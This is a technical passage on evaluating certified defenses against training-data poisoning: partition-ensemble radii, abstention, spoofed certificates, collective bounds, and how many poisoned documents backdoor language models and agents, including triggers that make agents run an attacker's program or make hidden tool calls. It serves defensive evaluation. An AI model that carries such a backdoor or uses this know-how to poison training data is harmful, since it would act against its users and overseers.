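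Levine and Feizi allow the attacker to spend the whole budget separately on each test image, so each image's certified radius already accounts for an attack on that image alone. But averaging the results over all test images can hide a weak class. If nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had a certified accuracy of 54% and the tenth had 14%, the overall figure would still be 50%. An evaluator should therefore ask for accuracy and certified accuracy by class, with the number of test images behind each figure. With 50 test images of a rare class, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

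The evaluator should also ask for the radii of the inputs whose predictions an attacker would most want to change. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose sales depend on a recommendation engine. Such a company has a reason to attack the predictions for its own product or a competitor's, and little interest in the rest.

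A radius applies only to the exact input that the models voted on. Another photo of the same object gets its own vote, which may be much closer. An attacker who supplies the test photo can take several and submit the one most likely to confuse the models. For an important object, the evaluator should therefore test many photos and report the lowest radius as well as the median.

Sometimes an attacker benefits from only one particular mistake. The usual radius covers any change in the prediction, so it depends on the runner-up. In the running example, a class with three votes trails the winner by 28, so changing the prediction to that class takes at least 14 poisons instead of ten. An evaluator can use the same vote count to compute a separate radius for each harmful mistake.

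### Stable predictions that are wrong

Some certified predictions are wrong even without an attack. Chen and colleagues used a 50-model ensemble equivalent to DPA to certify 5,320 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 predictions against ten changes, but 615 of the certified predictions were wrong.

The usual definition of a certificate does not require the certified prediction to be correct. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody use this definition in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021), and note that a learner usually cannot be sure its prediction is correct. Balcan and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "negative", which would have an unlimited certified radius on every input.

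Balcan and colleagues study a stronger guarantee, which requires the prediction to be correct. They assume that the true rule belongs to a known family of rules and labels all the clean data perfectly. If an attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the dataset, the true rule disagrees with at most a share η of the labels. The learner therefore considers every rule in the family that disagrees with at most that share. The true rule is among them, so if they all give the test input the same label, that label is correct.

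For example, suppose the rule is a cutoff between 0 and 1, with everything above it positive. The learner has 100 evenly spaced points whose labels switch at 0.5, and an attacker may have corrupted up to five of them. Any cutoff between about 0.45 and 0.55 disagrees with at most five labels, so the learner can guarantee its answers outside that range but not inside it.

Balcan and colleagues prove nearly matching limits on how many inputs any learner could cover in this way. The assumption about the true rule is hard to satisfy for photographs, though, because a family of neural networks flexible enough to contain a perfect classifier would probably also contain low-error networks that disagree about almost any given image. For an image ensemble, an evaluator therefore has to measure correctness on labeled test data, separately from the radius.

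### Forced abstention

A developer can make the system abstain when the radius is too small. The attacker then needs more poisons to cause a wrong answer but fewer to prevent any answer. The table shows the running example when the ensemble abstains below a radius of 5. It assumes the worst case, in which each poison moves one vote from the original winner to the runner-up.

| Poisons | Votes for the original winner and runner-up | Radius | Output |
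|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 to 12 | 9 | Original answer |
| 4 | 27 to 16 | 5 | Original answer |
| 5 | 26 to 17 | 4 | Abstains |
| 10 | 21 to 22 | 0 | Abstains |
| 14 | 17 to 26 | 4 | Abstains |
| 15 | 16 to 27 | 5 | Runner-up |
| 20 | 11 to 32 | 10 | Runner-up |

Without the rule, the attacker needs 10 poisons to change the answer. With it, the attacker needs 15 to get the runner-up past the threshold, but only 5 to stop the system from answering. Each time the threshold rises by one, the attacker needs one more poison to change the answer and one fewer to stop the system from answering.

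The rule also makes the system abstain when nobody attacks. In the ensemble that Chen and colleagues tested, 7,268 predictions had a radius of at least 5, so the system would abstain on the other 27% of images. It would be right on about 81% of the images it did classify, compared with about 70% of all images if it never abstained. Of those 7,268 predictions, 1,948 had a radius from 5 to 9, so five or fewer poisons aimed at any one of them might push it below the threshold.

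Bagging can abstain even without such a rule, because Jia and colleagues predict a class only if the lower limit for the leading class's share is above the upper limit for the runner-up's. With 1,000 models and ten classes, shares of 45% and 30% are far enough apart to certify one image with a 0.1% chance of error. If the same 0.1% has to cover 10,000 images, the limits overlap and the method abstains.

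*Improved Certified Defenses* points out that because a deployed system has no fixed number of test images, bagging's total chance of error keeps growing as it certifies more predictions. A developer can allow each prediction its own 0.1% chance of error, but then, on average, up to one radius in 1,000 could be too large. DPA doesn't have this problem because it counts its votes exactly.

The harm from forced abstention depends on what the system does when it abstains. If a spam filter delivers every email it abstains on, a spammer only needs to make it abstain. If it holds those emails for review, an attacker can delay a competitor's mail. When people review the cases, an attacker can overload them by triggering many abstentions, which delays everyone else's cases. Some systems, such as self-driving cars, may not have time to ask a person.

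Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that attackers can deliberately cause abstention. They attacked systems that certify predictions against small changes to the test input, using poisoned data to plant a backdoor that made certification fail whenever an input contained the trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of inputs that the system could certify by up to 95 percentage points. The defenses they adapted from earlier backdoor research had little or no effect.

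That result does not directly apply to a partition ensemble. One percent of 50,000 images is 500, far more than the 50-model ensemble can certify against, while a smaller attack can lower a DPA radius by at most one per insertion or deletion. But abstentions raise the same problem of what to do next, so an evaluator should ask who handles those cases, how many they can handle, and what happens when there are more.

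### Radii computed on poisoned data

Researchers usually measure certified accuracy on clean data, as Chen and colleagues did. The radius then shows how many changes a future attacker would need to make to the data to change a prediction. A deployed system computes the radius from data that may already contain poisons, so its prediction is guaranteed to match the one from clean data only if the two datasets are within the radius of each other.

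If that condition fails, the system can report a large radius for an answer the attacker chose, so a large radius is not evidence that the data is unpoisoned. Twenty poisons could turn the 31 to 12 vote into 11 to 32, and the ensemble would then give the wrong answer with a radius of 10, compared with 9 for the original correct answer. With 25 poisons, the wrong answer would have a radius of 15.

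There is a limit on how cheaply an attacker can do this. Suppose the clean data gives one answer with radius R, and the poisoned data gives another with radius R′. Then

> number of changes between the two datasets ≥ R + R′ + 1

To see why, suppose the datasets were only R + R′ changes apart. Making R of those changes to the clean data would produce a dataset within R changes of the clean data and within R′ of the poisoned data. Both guarantees would apply to it, so a model trained on it would have to give two different answers, which is impossible. In the example, R is 9 and R′ is 10, so 19 poisons are too few and the attacker needs at least 20.

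A radius of 10 means that either the clean data would give the same prediction or the attacker has made at least 11 changes. An evaluator can't determine which is true from the vote and needs evidence about the data, such as who could contribute, how much each contributor supplied and how hard it would have been to add 11 points.

Certificates against altered test inputs have a similar problem, which researchers call spoofing. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) changed images so that a smoothed classifier gave the wrong label with a large certified radius. They changed only the parts of each image that mattered most to the classifier, which made the changes harder to see. In one example, the original image had a radius of 0.40. After a change of size 4, the wrong label had a radius of 1.23.

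Vo and colleagues emphasize that the spoofed certificates are valid, since small changes to the altered image would not affect its label. Their example also fits the rule above, because the change of 4 is larger than the two radii combined. Some of their targeted attacks did not produce a certified wrong label but made the classifier abstain. At one noise setting, this happened in 84% of attempts with the smallest change they allowed.

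### Backdoor triggers at test time

For a backdoor, the evaluator has to compute the radius on the input with the trigger added. Suppose the clean ensemble votes 31 to 12 for the right class on an ordinary photo, but only 24 to 17 after an attacker adds a small patch. The patch lowers the radius from 9 to 3. Four poisons might be enough to make the backdoor work on that photo, even though the benchmark lists it as protected against nine poisons.

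Some patches cause more errors in the clean ensemble than others, and the attacker can choose among them. To guarantee a prediction against a set of triggers, the evaluator needs the smallest radius over the set, which is easy to find when the set is small. A white square of 5 by 5 pixels fits into a 32 by 32 image in 784 positions, so testing every position with all 50 models takes 39,200 predictions per photo. If the attacker can also choose the colors in the square, there are too many possibilities to test, and the evaluator needs a method that certifies predictions against combined changes to the test input and the training data.

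A system that computes a radius for each input it receives avoids part of this problem, because any trigger is already in the input. Suppose it labels a patched truck "airplane" with a radius of 9. If the training data contains at most nine changes, an ensemble trained on clean data would have given it the same label. The patch must therefore fool clean models too, which Wang and Feizi assume does not happen.

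Lorenz and colleagues similarly distinguish between certifying predictions during evaluation and certifying them in use. Evaluation results apply to later inputs only if those inputs resemble the test data, and an attacker can break this assumption by adding a trigger. Certifying each prediction in use is safer, but the system must then handle abstentions.

### Tighter radii from overlapping partitions

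Finite Aggregation, the variant of DPA with overlapping partitions, can certify some predictions that DPA leaves unprotected. It uses kd small partitions and kd models, and each partition contributes to d models. For r insertions or deletions, and leaving ties aside, the winning class c stays ahead of a rival c′ if

> sum of the r largest values of (1 + v_j(c) − v_j(c′)) ≤ k × (V(c) − V(c′))

Here V(c) is the share of all models that vote for c, and v_j(c) is the share among the d models that use partition j. The left side measures how much a poison in each partition could shift the vote. The value is 2, as in DPA, if all d models vote for the winner, and zero if they all already vote for the rival.

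In the paper's example, three of six DPA models vote "cat", one votes "dog", and the other two vote for other animals. One poison can change a "cat" vote to "dog" and create a 2 to 2 tie. Finite Aggregation trains twelve models with the same vote shares, so "cat" leads 6 to 2, and each partition contributes to two models. If no partition contributes to two "cat" models, one poison can remove only one "cat" vote while adding two "dog" votes, and "cat" still wins 5 to 4.

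On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this calculation gave 37.92% of test images a larger radius than the DPA formula did on the same models, by an average of 1.18. Certified accuracy rose most at ten changes, by 3.87 percentage points, but by only about half a point at 20 changes. The method therefore protects some images with moderate radii but does little against attacks close to the maximum of 25.

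### Collective certificates

A pointwise certificate allows for a different poisoned dataset for each test image. But a developer trains the system on only one dataset, so an attacker who wants to cause many mistakes has to make the same poisons work on many images. A collective certificate gives an upper bound on how many predictions one poisoned dataset can change.

*Improved Certified Defenses* explains the difference between pointwise and collective certified accuracy with two test images. An attacker may have enough poisons to change either prediction but not both. Pointwise certified accuracy is then 0%, because neither prediction is guaranteed on its own. Collective certified accuracy is 50%, because at least one prediction will stay correct.

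How many predictions an attack can change depends on which models vote for which images. Suppose there are 50 models and several images each have a vote of 31 to 12. Flipping any one of these images takes ten poisons, nearly all aimed at models that vote for its winner. Any two of the images share at least 12 such models, since 31 + 31 − 50 = 12, so the same ten poisons could flip both. With three images, there may be no model that votes for the winner on all three, and then ten poisons can't flip all of them.

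An evaluator can calculate how many predictions one poisoned dataset can change with the conditional certificate from Finite Aggregation. The certificate assumes that poisons can reach only a given set Q of partitions, so the sum on the left side of the formula includes only those partitions. The evaluator counts the test images that stay correct for each possible Q and takes the lowest count. With one poison and 50 DPA partitions, there are only 50 sets to check, and the collective certified accuracy is 68.79%, compared with 67.85% pointwise. A single poison might change any of about 230 correct predictions, but one poisoned dataset can change at most about 136 of them at once.

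With ten poisons there are about 10 billion sets of partitions, too many to check one by one. Chen and colleagues instead write the search as an integer program, an optimization problem in which each model is either corrupted or not:

> largest number of changed predictions = max over sets A of at most r models of (number of test images whose prediction changes if the models in A vote as the attacker wants)

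This problem can be given to a standard solver. On Electricity, a two-class dataset, with 20 models and an attacker allowed two insertions or deletions, the solver found that the attacker could change at most 179 of 10,000 predictions. Counting the pointwise failures gives 262.

CIFAR-10 was too large to solve exactly in the time they allowed, so they split the test images into smaller groups and added up the worst case for each group. The sum is an upper bound on the number of predictions one attack can change, because no attack can change more predictions in a group than the best attack on that group alone. The table shows the guaranteed number of correct predictions, out of 10,000, for their 50-model ensemble.

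| Insertions or deletions | Pointwise | Collective, all images at once | Collective, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,864 | 5,985 | 6,147 |
| 10 | 4,705 | 4,848 | 5,113 |

Solving for the images in groups gave a tighter bound than solving for all of them at once, because the solver ran out of time on the full problem and returned only a loose limit. If the solver could finish, the full problem would give the tightest bound. For ten changes, the collective bound guarantees 408 more correct predictions than the pointwise count, or about 4 percentage points.

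The collective bound does not identify those 408 predictions. The attacker can still choose which predictions to change, so the bound doesn't help someone who relies on a single prediction. It is the right measure when the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy. A developer worried about overloaded reviewers could use the same kind of calculation to bound the number of forced abstentions, by counting predictions that fall below the threshold instead of predictions that change.

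### Attacks guided by certificates

Publishing the radius of each prediction can help an attacker choose a target. An attacker with the full list for the 50-model ensemble could start with the roughly 230 correct predictions that have a radius of zero. The radius is only a lower bound, so those predictions may be harder to change than it suggests.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much certificates help attackers who alter test inputs in *Et Tu Certifications*. Their attack uses the certified radius in two stages. While the prediction is correct, no change smaller than the radius can cause a mistake, so the search can skip those changes. Once the prediction is wrong, the attacker can move the input back toward the original, within the radius of the wrong prediction, without losing the mistake. This makes the final change smaller and harder to notice.

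The attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks. Its median change was smaller by 11% on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet, although on ImageNet the attack succeeded less often than a standard attack. Cullen and colleagues recommend treating certificates and the vote shares used to compute them as highly confidential.

Their experiments did not involve poisoning, and the second stage would be harder to use against poisoning defenses because each step means retraining the models. Choosing a target from a list requires no retraining, so the recommendation makes sense for individual radii. But secrecy probably gives only modest protection, because an attacker with similar data can train a copy of a small ensemble and estimate which images have the closest votes. Withholding the radii from evaluators would also prevent them from checking the inputs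 that matter most. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to publish certified accuracy by class and attack size, and give the individual radii to the evaluator in confidence.

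## Running attacks inside and outside the certified radius

A certified radius is a lower bound on how many poisons it takes to change a prediction, and a working attack gives an upper bound. The test image with 31 votes against 12 has a radius of 9. If an attack with 60 poisons changes the prediction, the smallest successful attack uses between 10 and 60. An evaluator can narrow that range by finding an attack that uses fewer poisons or by proving a larger radius.

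Attacks with nine poisons or fewer cannot narrow it, but they come first because any success exposes a bug or a false assumption.

### Attacking inside the radius

The tester should submit these poisons the way an outsider would, for example through the upload page, so that they pass through every step that could copy, merge or move them. The tester can check thousands of predictions with one poisoned dataset, because after five insertions and a full retraining, every test image with a radius of at least 5 must keep its prediction. In the 50-model ensemble that Chen and colleagues tested, that would be 7,268 images. If any of those predictions changes, either the pipeline breaks an assumption or the code calculates the radius wrongly.

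The tester can check the calculation separately, without training anything, by editing the saved votes. In the running example, the prediction should stay the same when nine votes move from the winner to the runner-up and change when a tenth does. This takes seconds, so the tester can repeat it for every test image, including those where the runner-up wins ties, where an off-by-one error is most likely.

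Bagging certificates allow a small probability of error, so a single violation could be due to chance. The tester should draw new samples and try again before looking for a bug.

### Raising the budget past the radius

Once the attacks inside the radius have failed, the tester can measure what happens beyond it:

1. Choose the attacker's goal. Lowering overall accuracy and changing the prediction on one chosen image need different attacks and separate plots.
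2. Choose a range of budgets, from zero to the most that a real attacker could plausibly afford.
3. At each budget, design poisons against the ensemble, retrain it and measure its accuracy.
4. Train one undefended model on all the data, and attack it with the same number of poisons, designed for that model.
5. Plot certified accuracy, the ensemble's accuracy under attack and the undefended model's accuracy under attack on the same axes.

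The ensemble's accuracy under attack should never fall below its certified accuracy. If it does, the tester has found another bug. The gap between the two curves is the fraction of test points that the ensemble still classifies correctly under this attack but without a certificate, so a stronger attack might flip them.

Certified accuracy can reach zero for reasons unrelated to the models. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, give an example from MNIST. A state-of-the-art ensemble with 1,200 partitions had a certified accuracy of 0% against 600 poisons (1% of the training set), but an attack with three times as many poisons lowered an undefended network's accuracy only from over 99% to around 90%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a vote among 1,200 models cannot certify more than 600 changes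 even if they all agree, so certified accuracy at that budget was bound to be close to zero.

Suya and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pessimism. The certificate covers each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose new poisons for each one. It also allows for an attacker who modifies existing points, which many real attackers can't do. An attacker who can only insert points leaves all the clean data in place, which dilutes the effect of each poison. The DPA proof still counts a base classifier as compromised as soon as its training data includes one poison.

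The curve for the undefended model shows whether the defense is worth having. In results that Suya and colleagues quote, poisons equal to 3% of CIFAR-10, or 1,500 images, lowered an undefended network's accuracy from 95.2% to 81.5%. The 50-model ensemble is only 70% accurate even with no poisons. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a developer who cares only about average accuracy might do better without the ensemble. The ensemble looks much better for protecting a single chosen prediction, because three poisons can be enough to change one in an undefended model, as Carlini and Terzis showed.

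Testing a model against a weak attack can make it look more robust than it is. On MNIST, one attack with 3% poison raised a small network's error by 1.1 percentage points, and a stronger attack published soon afterward raised it by 9.6. A tester who had run only the first attack would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

### Counting how many votes each poison flips

Much of the gap between the bounds comes from the assumption that one poison always flips a base classifier's vote. A tester can measure how many poisons a flip takes. DPA does not inspect its training data, so crude poisons are enough, such as near-copies of the test image with the runner-up's label. The tester can send a copy to a particular partition by adding 1 to up to 49 of its 3,072 color values, a change too small to notice.

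For each of the 50 partitions, the tester inserts one such copy, retrains that partition's classifier and checks its vote, then repeats the test with 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies. At the 1.5 minutes per partition that Levine and Feizi report, this takes a little over six hours on one GPU for one test image. The partitions do not affect one another, so the tester can add up the results instead of running every combination.

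Suppose each of the 31 classifiers that vote for the winner needs three poisons to switch to the runner-up, each of the seven that vote for other classes needs one, and the winner also wins ties. The runner-up trails by 19 votes, so the attacker has to shift the margin by 20. Switching one of the winner's votes takes three poisons and shifts the margin by two, while switching a vote for another class takes one poison and shifts it by one. The attack that needs the fewest poisons switches seven of the winner's votes and six votes for other classes. It uses 27 poisons, and the runner-up wins 25 to 24.

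The tester should insert the poisons into the real partitions, with all their clean data, because a failed attack when training on the poisons alone does not prove they are harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor by themselves but reliably planted one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn which feature was the trigger.

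The results also vary with the data. When Suya and colleagues attacked undefended linear models with 3% poison, the error rose by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, about 9 on dog and fish photos, and over 30 on spam email. They attribute the differences to how far apart the classes are compared with their spread, and to how much the rules for valid data let a poison move the boundary between them. A count of flips per poison on digits is therefore weak evidence of how many poisons a spam filter can withstand.

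### EnsembleCert

The 27 poisons in the example are an upper bound on the number needed, because a better attack might need fewer than three per classifier. If three and one were proven minimums, the same sum would give a certificate, and the radius would be 26 instead of 9. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for label flips with EnsembleCert.

EnsembleCert computes how many labels in a partition an attacker would have to flip to switch that partition's classifier to each other class. It then finds the set of switches that lets some class overtake the winner with the fewest total flips, and certifies the prediction against one flip fewer. Searching through the many combinations of switches could be very slow, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare each rival with the original winner and ignore the other classes. If a third class takes the lead along the way, the attacker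 has already changed the prediction. This makes the search fast enough for large ensembles.

Finding the minimum for each classifier is harder, because flipping one label can change a neural network's training in complicated ways. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this problem by using infinitely wide networks. In theory, training such a network is equivalent to a much simpler calculation, in which the score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels. With their settings, the weights depend only on the images, so an attacker who flips labels cannot change them.

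The best attack is then easy to find. Suppose there are two classes, the sign of the score decides between them, and six training images contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, for a total of 7. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping one of the 3s lowers the score to 1, and flipping the other lowers it to −5, so changing the prediction takes at least two flips. With ten classes, finding the exact minimum for each class is too hard in general, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds that nearly coincide.

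| Dataset | Partitions | Median certified label flips |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 |

With ten partitions, vote counting alone could never certify more than five flips. The other 214 come from how many flips each classifier can withstand. With 1,000 partitions, each classifier has only about 50 labels and its vote is easy to change, so assuming that one flipped label is enough to change it reduces the certified radius very little.

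These figures come from strongly regularized models, which limit how much any one label can matter, so they do not show that small ensembles are always better. With weak regularization, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that more partitions raised the median. Levine and Feizi reached a median of 392, higher than the 219 here, with the same pretrained features and a different base classifier. Their median covers all test images, while EnsembleCert's covers only those that the ensemble classifies correctly, which makes EnsembleCert's figure look better.

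A single model can have a better certificate than an ensemble. On handwritten 1s and 7s, one model trained on all the data had a certified accuracy of about 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble of the same type of model had dropped to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ask whether partitioning increases or reduces a model's robustness, and it seems to reduce it for label flips and very stable models.

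EnsembleCert's certificates cover only label flips and, like those of SS-DPA, hold only if the images can be trusted. Its CIFAR-10 network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear step, so it is little more than a linear model on the features it takes as input.

The calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the error is at most proportional to ln(w)/√w, with high probability. Going from 1,000 units to 10,000 cuts that bound by a little more than half. An evaluator should therefore treat the radius for a real network as an approximation.

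### Certifying a whole training run

Other methods track how poisons could change an ordinary finite network during training. Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training keeps a range for each weight instead of a single value. At every step, it computes how far the allowed poisons could push the weight up or down and widens the range to match. If every combination of weights in the final ranges gives the same prediction, no allowed attack can change that prediction. The method can handle insertions, deletions and limited changes to existing points.

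The ranges widen quickly. Suppose each batch has 100 points, an attacker can replace two of them, training clips each point's gradient to between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Replacing a gradient of −1 with one of +1 changes it by 2, so two poisoned points can shift the average by 0.04 and the weight by 0.004. After 500 steps, that adds up to 2 in each direction, which is large for a typical weight. The ranges actually grow faster than this, because the clean points' gradients depend on the weights and become uncertain too.

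The ranges also include combinations of weights that no single poisoned dataset could produce, so a failure to certify doesn't mean that an attack exists. Any guarantee the method gives is still valid. Tests have so far used only small networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have used the method inside EnsembleCert to certify finite networks, and it suits this use better than certifying one large model.

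Exact certification removes this looseness but takes a great deal of computation. Sosnin and colleagues encode a model's whole training run as a mixed-integer program and use a standard solver to search for the worst attack. The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proved limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, there is no gap between attack and certificate. If the solver runs out of time first, both the attack and the limit are still valid. A tester can also give the solver a known attack as a starting point.

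The experiments use linear models and datasets of 80, 100 and 320 training points, with an hour of computing time for each problem. On the 100-point dataset, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only for five or fewer label flips. With six or more, it returned a valid bound that might be too pessimistic. Methods based on ranges certified nothing. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned point is a large share of the data.

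Neither method can certify any of the 50 networks in the running example. Exact certification could still be useful on a toy version of a system, where it would show how loose a bound that needs less compute is.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Better proofs cannot raise the certified radius indefinitely, because a large enough attack does succeed. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* estimates the limit as N/n poisons, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples the best possible learner needs. Under the conjecture, an attacker with more poisons than that can reduce any learner to guessing. This attacker knows how the clean data is distributed and can delete points as well as insert them.

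The simplest case the paper proves is a learner that can already sort images perfectly into groups but does not know the groups' names. With ten classes, it needs on the order of ten labeled examples to learn them. Suppose the dataset has 50,000 images, 5,000 of each class. If an attacker relabels half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats, both groups have the same mixture of labels, and no learner can tell which is which. This takes 5,000 label flips, a tenth of the dataset.

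The general argument compares two possible worlds with different right answers for the test input. If only a small share δ of the data differs between them, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make one world look like the other by changing about δN points. A task that takes many examples to learn is therefore easy to poison. This argument supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it for every task.

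In the running example, each base classifier learns from 1,000 images. If n is also 1,000, N/n is 50. The ensemble's maximum radius of 25 is of the same order, so a better way of counting votes probably won't raise it tenfold.

An evaluator can use the conjecture to judge whether a requirement is realistic, but not to set a precise limit, because it omits the constant factor and nobody knows n for most real tasks. Suya and colleagues also point out that it can be too pessimistic about attackers who can only insert points and want to lower overall accuracy.

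### How many poisons language models take

Researchers have measured how many poisons some attacks on language models need, so an evaluator can compare a certified radius with a realistic attack budget. In the best-known study, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. They trained 72 models, and the result also held for those trained on half or double the usual amount of data. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisons the attack needed.

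Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor, which only produces gibberish, would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

Later studies found that more dangerous behavior took more poisoned examples to produce. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. A trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an existing agent to make hidden tool calls, in 161 runs with different mixes of clean and poisoned examples.

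| Study | Stage poisoned | Poisons that worked | Poisons that failed or barely worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents | 100 documents |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, followed by clean training as an agent | About 500,000 documents: 20% of prompts | 2,500 documents: 1.4% of prompts |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Usually from about 1,000 examples | Fewer than 750 examples |

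Hu and colleagues' percentages come from single training runs with a rare string as the trigger, and they count a prompt as a success if the attack worked at least once in 32 tries. With a more natural trigger, a folder path containing a company's name, 500,000 documents succeeded on 92.7% of prompts. *SilentCall* found that about 750 poisons were the minimum even when they made up half the data, which confirms that the count matters more than the share but also shows that 250 is not a universal number.

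The studies disagree about whether larger models are at greater risk after further training. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference for one brand over another, and found that larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning. In their largest model, the shift toward the attacker's brand fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning overwrites a general preference but doesn't change the response to a trigger that is absent from the fine-tuning data.

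Getting the documents into the dataset may be harder than writing them. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker posting comments would have to try 100,000 to a million web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. Most pages have no comment section, so at the rates they measured, the attacker would post roughly 6,000 comments. They also found that having a model rewrite the web text before training, as some developers do, removes the gibberish attack, so the 250-document attack might fail against such a pipeline. About two-thirds of false claims survive the rewriting.

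In its own account of the study, Anthropic similarly argues that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents does, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. For a partition ensemble, a very long page is still one poison if the hash assigns whole pages. But if the pipeline splits pages before hashing, one page can reach many partitions, and the evaluator has to count every piece.

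A radius of 9 documents is far too small by any of these counts. An attacker can insert 250 documents, and could insert many more by buying expired domains.

### Whether partitioning is affordable at that scale

Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 base models, even if all of them agree. If their votes were as divided as in the running example, it would take about 1,300. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful assistant.

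Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training 500 such models would take about 1/500 as much compute as training the single large one, and is not the obstacle. The developer could instead give every model 13 billion parameters and use about the same total training compute as the single model. But each would be trained on only 1/500 of the data it needs, and all 500 would have to run to produce each word of an answer.

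An ensemble of 20 is more realistic. Each model would train on 13 billion tokens, enough for 650 million parameters, and running all 20 would take about as much compute as running the large model. Answers would be worse because each model is much smaller. The certified radius could not exceed 10 documents.

The actual resistance could be much higher. If each of the 20 models takes 100 to 250 documents to backdoor, as the models in the study did, controlling ten of them would take 1,000 to 2,500. The attacker would also need a backdoor with a consistent output, because poisoned models that each produced different gibberish would not win the vote. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and a better attack might need fewer documents. No method like EnsembleCert yet exists to turn the estimate into a guarantee for language models.

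The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a human preference dataset to try to make models trained on it mention a particular name or topic, and compared a single model with an ensemble of 20.

| Target | Attack success, single model | Attack success, ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.08% | 0.00% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.56% |

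A vote among 20 models cannot certify anything against that much poison, yet the attack almost always failed. Ghitu and Wicker took the attack from an existing test framework and did not design it to defeat a vote. An attacker who knew about the ensemble could concentrate the poisons in just over half the partitions, so an evaluator should try that before relying on these numbers.

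## Judging how much assurance a narrow certificate gives

A certified radius of 9 images can be valid and still leave a developer unsure whether to use the defense. Researchers disagree about how much such a narrow guarantee is worth, which depends largely on what attacks outside the guarantee an attacker could use instead.

### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". Security theater makes people feel safer without making them safer. They write mainly about evasion attacks, which alter the test input.

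A certified radius is the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Researchers usually describe that input as an adversarial example, meaning one altered to fool the model. Cullen and colleagues point out that this is true only if the original input is clean and the model classifies it correctly. Researchers can check that on labeled test data, but a deployed system has no labels. If an attacker has already altered the input, the radius may be the distance to an input the model classifies correctly. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal a deployer gets from a certification method is a missing certificate.

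They also worry that a developer who believes in the guarantee will see no need for other protections. They compare this with differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can end up being used as advertising. They have no data on how users interpret certificates, so this part of the argument is plausible but untested.

Another objection is that the attacker may not measure changes the way the certificate does. For example, if a small color image has 3,072 pixel values and the certified L2 radius is 1, an attacker who changes every value by slightly more than 0.018 is outside the radius, because 0.018 × √3,072 is about 1.

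Cullen and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Only people with trusted access to the model should see its certificates.
- Researchers should compare methods by memory, computing time and how easily the work can be split across machines.
- Tests should use data that resembles the intended use, and should explain what a radius means for that data.
- Certificates should cover more kinds of change and more kinds of model.
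- Developers should share open code that outsiders can audit, as OpenDP, a software project for differential privacy, does.

### Which objections apply to poisoning

The first objection applies to poisoning too. Twenty poisons can turn the 31 to 12 vote into a wrong answer with a radius of 10. But a developer may be able to count the training images that came from strangers, whereas the recipient of a suspicious photo usually can't measure how far it is from an original they have never seen. If eight of the 50,000 images came from strangers and the rest from the company's own cameras, the collected data differs from clean data by at most eight insertions. A radius of 9 then guarantees that clean data would have given the same answer. The objection still holds for a developer who scraped the images from the web, because they have no such count.

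The mismatch in measurement is worse for poisoning, because no fixed factor converts a number of images to a number of web domains. One domain can supply any number of images. The L2 radius, by contrast, can be converted to a limit per pixel value by dividing it by a known factor, about 55 in the example.

The call for audited code also applies here. Levine and Feizi found the shared normalization constants in code they had borrowed from another project, and other teams could easily have copied the same error. However, a poisoning radius is easier to interpret than an L2 radius, because most people can judge whether a stranger could upload ten photos, but few could say what an L2 distance of 1 means.

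### The case for certificates

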